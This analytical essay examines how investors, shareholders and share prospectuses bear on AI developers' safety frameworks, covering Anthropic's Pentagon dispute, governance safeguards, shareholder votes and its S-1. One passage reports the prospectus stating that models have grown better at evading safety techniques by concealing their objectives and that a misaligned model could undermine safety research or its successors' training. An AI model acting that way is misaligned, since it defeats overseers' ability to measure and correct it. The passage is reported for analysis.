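The department's arguments are good reasons to buy from someone else, and they may also justify removing Claude from systems where a refusal would be dangerous. They are much weaker reasons for Hegseth's attempt to stop a contractor from using Claude for its accounting. Lin said the department was free to choose its supplier, and Anthropic agreed, so the department could have protected its authority over operations by ending the contract.

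Anthropic's two objections also differ in strength. The objection about reliability is weaker, because the department already tests each new model before using it and could judge reliability for itself. That objection will also weaken as models improve. The objection to surveillance would apply even if Claude never made a mistake, because it concerns a gap that Congress has left in the law. One company's contract can fill that gap only while its competitors refuse the same work.

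### The lesson for other suppliers

The department rejected Anthropic as a supplier over two prohibitions in its usage policy, which meets the test of a policy whose content changes a buyer's decision. But the department wanted a looser policy, which gave other developers a reason to set fewer limits on use.

Whether a supplier might keep its limits by negotiating discreetly depends on which court was right about the government's motive. Lin thought the government would probably have "quietly made a deal" with Anthropic after punishing it in public, which suggests that discretion might work. If Katsas was right, refusing the term was enough to bring on the designation, and discretion would not have helped.

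Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In a supporting brief, seventeen former American officials warned that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

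Some people at competing companies also saw a threat to themselves. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and that Microsoft filed one as a company. Microsoft's support carries some weight because it might have gained sales from Anthropic's exclusion.

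Henderson's word "upfront" matters because a buyer can easily see and reject a restriction in a contract. If the government punishes suppliers for writing restrictions down, a supplier that still objects to some uses may be tempted to train its model to avoid them and say little about it, which is the kind of hidden behaviour the department says it fears.

Other suppliers may also conclude that a leading model gives them some protection, and a company with an ordinary model could expect less patience from officials. While the designation was in force, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, began using it in April.

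### What the refusal cost and whether it paid

Anthropic lost work worth up to $200 million under the 2025 agreement, and some other business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". These customers presumably did not want Claude for surveillance or weapons, but they had to consider how dealing with Anthropic might affect their own government business.

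Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Lin's order records only a forecast. Anthropic expected revenue from defence contractors and related customers to fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", if all the government's measures took full effect. Lin's injunction stopped most of those measures within a month. Anthropic had a legal interest in a high estimate because it had to show serious harm to win the injunction.

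There is less evidence that Anthropic gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth's announcement, which suggests that some consumers approved of the refusal or at least heard of Claude because of it. But downloads of a free app bring in little revenue by themselves, and no published figures show how many corporate contracts the refusal won. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

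The dispute did not deter investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Government lawyers argued that the rise in Anthropic's valuation showed the company had suffered no lasting harm, and Lin replied that her injunction had held back the harm. Investors may have admired the refusal, expected Anthropic to win in court, or thought a $200 million contract mattered little to a company of that size.

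## What private investors and shareholders ask about safety

Anthropic's investors kept investing during its dispute with the Pentagon, but that is little evidence of what they think of its safety framework. Private investors are well placed to ask about it because they put in billions of dollars at a time, negotiate first, and can request documents that the public never sees. Shareholders in a listed company such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, mostly rely on what the company publishes and vote once a year.

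### Safety in funding announcements

When it announced its $65 billion round in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it expected the money to advance its research on safety and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), expand its computing power, and scale its products and partnerships. It listed safety first but gave no amounts, so readers could not tell how much of the money would go to safety research. The announcement did not mention the RSP, which Anthropic had loosened three months earlier.

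Four lead investors explained their enthusiasm in the same announcement. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital cited Claude's large-scale adoption and the company's momentum. Marc Stad of Dragoneer called the technological progress "breathtaking" and thought its commercial use had barely begun. Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital said Claude was learning how businesses actually operate. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest to mentioning safety when he said that a company's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum" had rarely reinforced each other so completely. Anthropic describes its mission in terms of safety, but Mehta had just praised the staff's sense of purpose, so he may have meant only that they work hard.

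Anthropic raised $30 billion in its previous round, in February. It said the money would pay for frontier research, product development and infrastructure, and credited these with making it the market leader in AI for business and coding.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. An investor who believed this had good reason to worry about a strict safety framework, or any other policy that could delay a model by six months.

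If investors thought a reputation for safety was the main reason to buy, at least one of the four would probably have mentioned it. However, announcements are publicity, and investors have no reason to share their full thinking with competitors. A fund manager who valued the RSP as protection against a ruinous accident might well not have said so.

### Conditions attached to the money

Neither announcement mentions a term that would let investors withhold or withdraw money if Anthropic broke the RSP. A confidential contract could contain one.

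OpenAI's investors have attached conditions to its governance, though not for safety reasons. In October 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion and reportedly gained the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. At the time, a non-profit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, including money from partners, but could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors can evidently make billions of dollars conditional on a change in governance, and in these deals they wanted fewer limits on their returns.

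A large investor could use the same leverage for safety. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with potential acquirers and financial auditors under strict controls. A fund about to invest a billion dollars could ask, under similar controls, for the full test results behind a Risk Report, or for evidence that staff had followed the RSP. Public documents are a poor substitute because, according to Brundage and colleagues, such documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or show whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

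### How governance can protect a policy from investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and suggests that some investors may value the shares less because of it.

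Public benefit corporation status helps directors who want to resist investors. If they hold back a profitable model, they can defend the decision as part of the balancing of interests that the law requires. But the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not specify how much weight directors must give safety or require a safety framework.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance safety against other interests. In an unlisted company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Someone injured in an attack that a model had made possible could not sue the directors under this duty, and many shareholders would be more likely to complain that the directors had given safety too much weight than too little.

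Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is a second protection against investor pressure. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the trustees to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. They could therefore replace directors who gave in to investors. However, they do not decide on individual releases, and the RSP requires their explicit approval only in one narrow case.

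Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety. On his reading, the founders are the RSP's main protection from investors, but they can also loosen the policy whenever they choose.

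In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated terms before they let the restructuring proceed. Under Delaware's terms, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

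| Safeguard | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit corporation status | Directors must weigh the public benefit as well as profit | Any particular safety policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of some directors, with a majority as the original aim | Most release decisions; any outcome that the founders and employees unite to overrule |
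| OpenAI Foundation | The appointment and removal of the company's directors | Loyalty from staff and investors who oppose its decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Extra safeguards, or a halt to a release | A change of directors, which is up to the foundation's board |

A board's formal powers can fail under pressure. OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The investors had no vote, but many employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a high price, so their financial interests were close to the investors'.

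### Shareholder proposals on AI

A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule lets shareholders with a modest, long-held stake put a request to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority, though doing so is embarrassing.

Shareholder support for AI proposals is low and falling. Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, counted more than nine AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, the highest number so far (*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

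| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour | Estimated support without founders' or insiders' special shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.29% | No estimate |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.37% | No estimate |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | 0.46% | No estimate |
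| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.36% | No special shares |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on checks against human rights abuses | 26.34% | No special shares |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | No special shares |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Formal duty for the audit committee to oversee AI | 3.73% | 11.5% |
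| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |

In proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, shareholders asked about harms that already produce lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. The proposal about misinformation, for example, listed cases against Google in Delaware, Minnesota and Brazil. None of the ten shareholder proposals concerned AI-assisted weapons, AI beyond human control or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

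### How the boards replied

Alphabet (2026) opposed all three of that year's requests on AI governance, misinformation and data. Its board cited the company's AI Principles (a general statement from 2018), its annual Responsible AI Progress Report, its Secure AI Framework for protecting AI systems from attack, and the model cards it publishes with new models. The board did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Alphabet (2025) answered the request about advertising similarly, citing its human rights programme and the AI Principles.

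The board had little reason to mention the Frontier Safety Framework in its replies about misinformation and training data, which the framework does not address. The framework's absence from the reply about the audit committee is more striking, because those shareholders wanted to know who on the board was responsible for overseeing AI. But the framework does not specify who gives approval, so citing it would not have helped the board much.

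SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, had filed this request together with the American fund manager Parnassus and the Danish pension fund PFA. It complained that Alphabet's board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI risks. In October 2025, Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the written duties of the board's committees and created a Risk and Compliance Committee. The board then cited the new committee as a reason to reject the request. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data company, treats the new committee as a sign that the request had already influenced the company. That seems unlikely, because the request objects to the October 2025 changes and so must have come after them.

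The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked Meta for a report on improper data use in AI. The board's reply in Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) described the company's internal risk review, privacy disclosures and membership of groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but did not cite Meta's safety framework. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, the board recommended rejecting all six outside proposals, according to GeekWire.

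In these exchanges at Alphabet and Meta, it appears that shareholders did not ask the companies to improve their safety frameworks and the boards did not cite the frameworks to reassure them.

### Votes without the founders

Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they hold 58.9% of the votes while making up 6.9% of the shares. Most belong to the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support among other shareholders by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board and excluding those votes. This raises estimated support for the data report from 12.21% to 37.6%. The true figure would be lower if any Class B shares voted in favour.

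At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes. If he voted all of them against the data report, the 10.2% support came entirely from the other 39.2%, so other shareholders cast at least 26% of their votes in favour.

Microsoft has no such shares, yet Microsoft (2025) reported 13.36% support for a report on the same subject. This suggests that founder control explains only part of the low support for AI proposals. Alphabet's and Meta's outside shareholders may worry more about data than Microsoft's do because both companies have paid large privacy penalties.

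Outside shareholders do vote against management when their own power or money is at stake. By the same estimate, about 96% of Alphabet's votes outside Class B were for giving every share one vote, and only about 41% were for the executives' pay. Just 11.5% were for having the audit committee oversee AI. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may fear overloading audit committees. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that investors have studied how the company manages its most dangerous models.

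The shareholder requests with the most support at Microsoft concerned what its customers do. 27.48% voted for a report on its data operations in countries with serious human rights problems, and 26.34% for a report on its human rights checks. Shareholders were due to vote again on the request about human rights checks on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the backers of that request want to know whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and they hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. They are concerned with the kind of limits found in a usage policy, and want Microsoft to look harder at military uses. The Pentagon, by contrast, punished Anthropic for restricting such uses.

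### What funds say and how they vote

Several European funds have voted in line with their stated concerns. In *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, Schelde (2025) presented the request for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising on behalf of AkademikerPension, the Danish pension fund whose investments he runs. He said shareholders had been raising the subject with Alphabet since 2021. In 2026 the asset managers Comgest, Kutxabank Gestión and Anima said in advance that they would support the misinformation request, according to PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. Anima said an independent assessment would help shareholders find gaps in the company's existing measures.

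Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, published its expectations on AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to explain how they use it and manage the risks. These expectations are broad enough to cover catastrophic risk, but a company could meet them without setting any thresholds for dangerous AI abilities. In 2024, the fund supported a request for Apple to report on its use of AI.

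The biggest American asset managers rarely support requests of this kind. By their own accounts, BlackRock supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals in the 2024 voting year, and Vanguard supported none of the 400 it considered in the United States. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) attributes the wider decline in support for climate-related requests to disappointing results and a political backlash. Support for AI requests shows a similar decline. The campaign group Open MIC calculated in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) that 45.7% of Alphabet's independent shareholders had supported a request on AI misinformation. Two years later, a differently worded request on the subject got an estimated 28.6% support outside Class B shares.

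Fund managers may vote differently from the people whose money they invest. When shareholders asked Amazon to set up a board committee on AI risks, 45% of customers surveyed by the pension provider PensionBee supported the idea, but the proposal won only 10% of the vote, according to FF News.

In principle, a fund that owns shares in every listed company has an unusually strong financial reason to want strict AI safety frameworks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs an AI developer 5 and prevents expected losses of 100 across all listed companies, including 3 for the developer. An investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else pays 0.05 for the safeguard and saves 0.03, so would rather the developer dropped it. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company also pays 0.05 but saves 1.

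The fund's manager has less incentive to judge a framework than this arithmetic suggests. The work requires expensive specialists, and every competing fund would share the benefit without paying for them. A manager that sells cheap index funds has little to gain by being the first to hire them. Several large funds could solve this by sharing the cost, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend that investors help fund independent checks on the quality of AI audits.

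Shareholders may soon find it harder to put such questions to a vote. The SEC has proposed abolishing the federal rule that gives them access to the ballot, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Amazon's latest meeting suggests what could happen under weaker federal oversight. In 2025, SEC staff reviewed Amazon's attempts to exclude twelve proposals, and four still reached a vote. In 2026, the staff stopped reviewing such attempts. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis.

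## What share prospectuses say about safety

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it has to tell buyers in detail what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about three and a half weeks before its shares began trading. Nearly a third of the 335 pages deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful there than in an interview or a funding announcement.

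### What an S-1 is for

The prospectus, the main part of an S-1, describes the company's business, finances, ownership and plans for the money it raises. SEC staff read drafts and can ask for changes, and the company cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or confirmed that the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors therefore cannot assume that the SEC has checked whether Anthropic follows the RSP.

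SEC rules require a prospectus to include a section on risk factors, the things that make the investment speculative or risky. These disclosures inform buyers and protect the company. Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for three months, sales disappoint and the share price falls. Shareholders who sue would have to argue that Anthropic hid the risk of a delay, and its lawyers could point to the prospectus's warning about delayed releases. American courts are also reluctant to treat a hopeful forecast as misleading if the company gave specific warnings alongside it.

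This protection encourages long lists, because adding a warning takes only a paragraph, while omitting one could lead to a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list is still unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

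To judge how candid a company has been, it helps more to notice whether a warning describes a possible event or a past one than to look at the warning's length. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by presenting a past event as a mere possibility, so a change from "may" to "have" in a prospectus usually indicates that the event has happened.

### Safety as an attraction and a cost

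Anthropic says in the prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract companies as customers, and that it could therefore lose customers over a perceived safety lapse. It also says that precautions such as delayed releases could slow it down relative to its rivals.

The claim about attracting customers is a more cautious version of Daniela Amodei's remark that safety is good for business, though the caution may only reflect how lawyers write. "Positioning" is a marketing term for how customers see a company compared with its competitors, and customers can see Anthropic as the careful one without having read the RSP.

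The word "perceived" matters for the same reason. Anthropic describes a real incentive, but it is an incentive to avoid visible failures, and many of the RSP's commitments concern things customers cannot see.

### What a delay could cost

Anthropic also told investors that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. That is at least $13.6 billion of the $16.956 billion total that Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

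A month's delay would probably cost less than $4.5 billion, because many customers would keep paying for an older model in the meantime. Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey suggests that most customers who adopt a new model were already paying the same supplier for an older one.

The cost depends on what customers would have done instead. The table below covers the case where Anthropic released none of those recent models in time for the third quarter. Its actual operating loss that quarter was $567 million, and the last column holds its costs at their actual level.

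| What customers do without the new models | Revenue lost in the quarter | Operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend just as much on older models | None | $0.6 billion |
| Withdraw a tenth of what they spent on the new models | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Spend only as much in total as in the second quarter | $5.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Withdraw everything they spent on the new models | $13.6 billion | $14.1 billion |

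The assumption about costs is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic would need less computing power if it sold less. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter costs went on computers rented at short notice, some of which it might have done without. But Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, which it will have to pay even if a model is late. A delay does much more financial harm to a company with large fixed costs than to one that can cut spending when sales fall.

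A delay for safety would also rarely hold up every model at once. Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class models, its most capable, from general release between February and June 2026 while it went on selling others. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue might have grown even faster without the delay, but the delay did not stop it from growing.

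Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when a Mythos-class model was on general sale. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors', but also mentions data retention issues with Claude Fable, which Anthropic discusses in the prospectus. Some customers insist on zero data retention, so retaining data as a safeguard may have reduced sales.

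A single calculation can combine Anthropic's warnings about lapses and delays, again using some invented numbers. Suppose a visible safety failure would drive away a tenth of revenue for a year, which is $6.8 billion at the third-quarter rate, and a three-month delay would cost the $1.4 billion in the second row of the table. A company interested only in money would then accept the delay if it cut the chance of a visible failure by more than about 20 percentage points, since 20% of 6.8 is about 1.4. Few safeguards are likely to reduce the chance that much. Many could still be worth having because they protect people a failure would injure, but this calculation counts only the company's losses.

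### Catastrophe as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. "Could" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the same word appears in warnings about office leases. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far higher than most people would guess from "could".

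According to Nolan, Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It says its ability to measure their alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) "may decline as a result". It also says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors.

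An investor judging the RSP should take these passages seriously, because the policy relies on tests to establish how dangerous a model is. Anthropic warns that some of its measurements may become less reliable as models improve. It has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this, though it has a legal reason to mention it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. That is a fair description of the filing, since a prospectus covers harm to other people only to the extent that it could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Anthropic warns, for example, that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe, in which case shareholders might bear some of the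 losses. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a prospectus for the public, though Anthropic decides what to redact from them.

Mowshowitz objects more to the tone. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. In the same month, Amodei answered a critic with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. That list suggests a greater readiness to lose money than Mowshowitz saw in the prospectus. Anthropic did warn investors about delayed releases, however, so the list and the prospectus differ only in emphasis.

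The prospectus also presents the company's caution as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The risk was real, since the Pentagon had already tried to cut the company off. An investor who accepted both warnings would want Anthropic to be careful enough to avoid a lapse without drawing so much attention to its caution that it provokes a fight with the government.

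### Who can change the policy

In June 2026, PitchBook (2026) analysts scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to settle between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 appeared. They wanted to know whether Dario and Daniela Amodei would have founder control, whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status, and whether the company had a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. These are sensible questions about control and supply, but an analyst could answer them all without reading Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

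On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic explained who controls the company. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. That share gives them no claim on profits, and its votes do not depend on how much other stock they own. Members of the public who bought Class A shares get one vote per share.

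Everyone else's votes therefore come to 49.9%, so the founders could defeat a proposal about the RSP even if every other shareholder supported it. Google's and Meta's founders have similar power through large blocks of shares with extra votes, whereas Anthropic has fixed its founders' majority in advance. The stock exchange calls this a "controlled company" and exempts such companies from some of its rules on independent directors.

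Buying Anthropic's shares therefore gives an investor no say over the next revision of the RSP. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz found the same approach in the prospectus. Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", its ideas about controlling the speed of AI development, only if its competitors do too.

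### The threshold Anthropic met during the sale

Anthropic announced in its second amendment to the S-1, on 10 November, that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner explains that a developer can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one, and in this case Anthropic relied on its expectation of one.

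Anthropic changed the wording in stages. In October, it warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it kept the admission, announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Rijo describes the 2 November amendment mainly as an update of the accounts, so the new text on safety was easy to miss.

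The admission about the past is more valuable than most of the 69,800 words around it. A policy that requires extra precautions once research accelerates is less useful if the company notices the acceleration too late. Anthropic had written about this as a possibility before telling investors that it had happened.

Other evidence also suggested that the threshold was close. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Investors could not judge for themselves, because Anthropic did not say in the filing which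 future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts, which Anthropic had redacted to keep them from competitors.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said in a system card the day before that it would publish more about this soon. Even so, people who follow the RSP learned from a document written for share buyers that the company had met one of its thresholds. The share sale seems to have made the news public sooner than the safety policy alone would have, which gives some support to the idea that investors' money can make a framework more meaningful.

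Investors had a reason to welcome the news, though. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. For a shareholder, the threshold is therefore a sign that the plan is working. The RSP treats it as a sign of danger, and Anthropic plans to respond by closely recording important development work, doing more ambitious security research and systematically checking its models' alignment.

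### The offering and the first day

Anthropic opened its roadshow, a series of presentations to large investors, on the day it filed the second amendment. At the time, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Demand was strong enough for it to raise both numbers.

| Stage | Shares | Price | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan of 10 November | 825 million | $70 to $78 | $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion |
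| Sale agreed on 18 November | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| Closing on 20 November, with extra shares for the banks | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |

When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had privately bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, bringing the total to about $119.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the $93.5 billion public offering, and Anthropic received about $91.6 billion. Many news reports give lower totals because they were published before the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

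Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

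Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public five months before Anthropic. It raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and its shares rose 19% on the first day. The two companies had similar first-day gains even though the Future of Life Institute's 2025 gradings put xAI well below Anthropic for safety. The comparison is loose, because most SpaceX investors were buying it for its rockets and satellites. A first-day rise also measures only how far the banks set the price below what the market would pay. Anthropic could have raised about $16 billion more by selling at the closing price, and investors would have gained from that discount whether or not they valued the company's safety work.

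### Why the price does not reveal a view of the RSP

A share price combines everything that buyers think about a company. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, so an investor could have bought its shares for that growth while considering the RSP a waste of money or much too weak.

Professional estimates of Anthropic's value also vary too much to show the effect of a policy. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs suggested in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a ninth of its value at the first close. If the RSP added 5% to the company's value, shareholders would gain about $65 billion, but nobody could detect that gain among disagreements of this size.

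Investors first saw the proposed price range on the day they learned about the threshold for accelerated research, so there is no earlier range to compare it with. Constantin also reports that a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the final price. The large investors had already placed their orders by then.

Some of the buyers had other reasons to invest. The seven companies in the private sale include cloud computing providers and makers of the chips and memory that AI needs, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone. Google therefore has an interest in Anthropic's survival that does not depend on how Anthropic tests for weapons risks. The shares these companies bought carry no votes, so the companies cannot use them to press for a different policy.

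Investors may still have considered the RSP. Many large funds employ people who read risk factors closely, and some may have offered a lower price because of delays, catastrophic risk or founder control. Others may have decided not to invest, which a successful sale would not show. A better test would look at a day when Anthropic changed its policy and little else happened. Even before the shares were listed, Mowshowitz used prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. Researchers could now use the share price to estimate the effect of the next version of the RSP.

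### Warnings and promises

Critics can reasonably object that the warnings bind no one. Anthropic told investors that it might delay a release for safety but did not promise to delay any. It warned of a catastrophe and continued to build the technology. The 93 pages describe much of what could go wrong, but they give readers no right to make Anthropic prevent it.

But statements in a prospectus have to be true, and investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading ones. Customers have no such remedy when a developer breaks its safety framework. The changes of early November suggest that the threat of lawsuits works. Anthropic replaced a vague possibility with an admission, and an expectation with a decision, while it was trying to sell more than $50 billion of shares.

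But this kind of legal exposure gives a company a reason to describe its safety policy accurately, not to make the policy strict. If Anthropic told investors that it would stop development at a certain threshold and then carried on, it could face expensive lawsuits. If it said only that it would consider the matter carefully, it would face very little risk. A company that wants to avoid being caught in a false statement about its safety policy can either follow the policy or promise less, and promising less is cheaper. The founders have the votes to choose either course. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report material changes to its risk factors every quarter, so shareholders should at least hear about a policy change large enough to affect their money.

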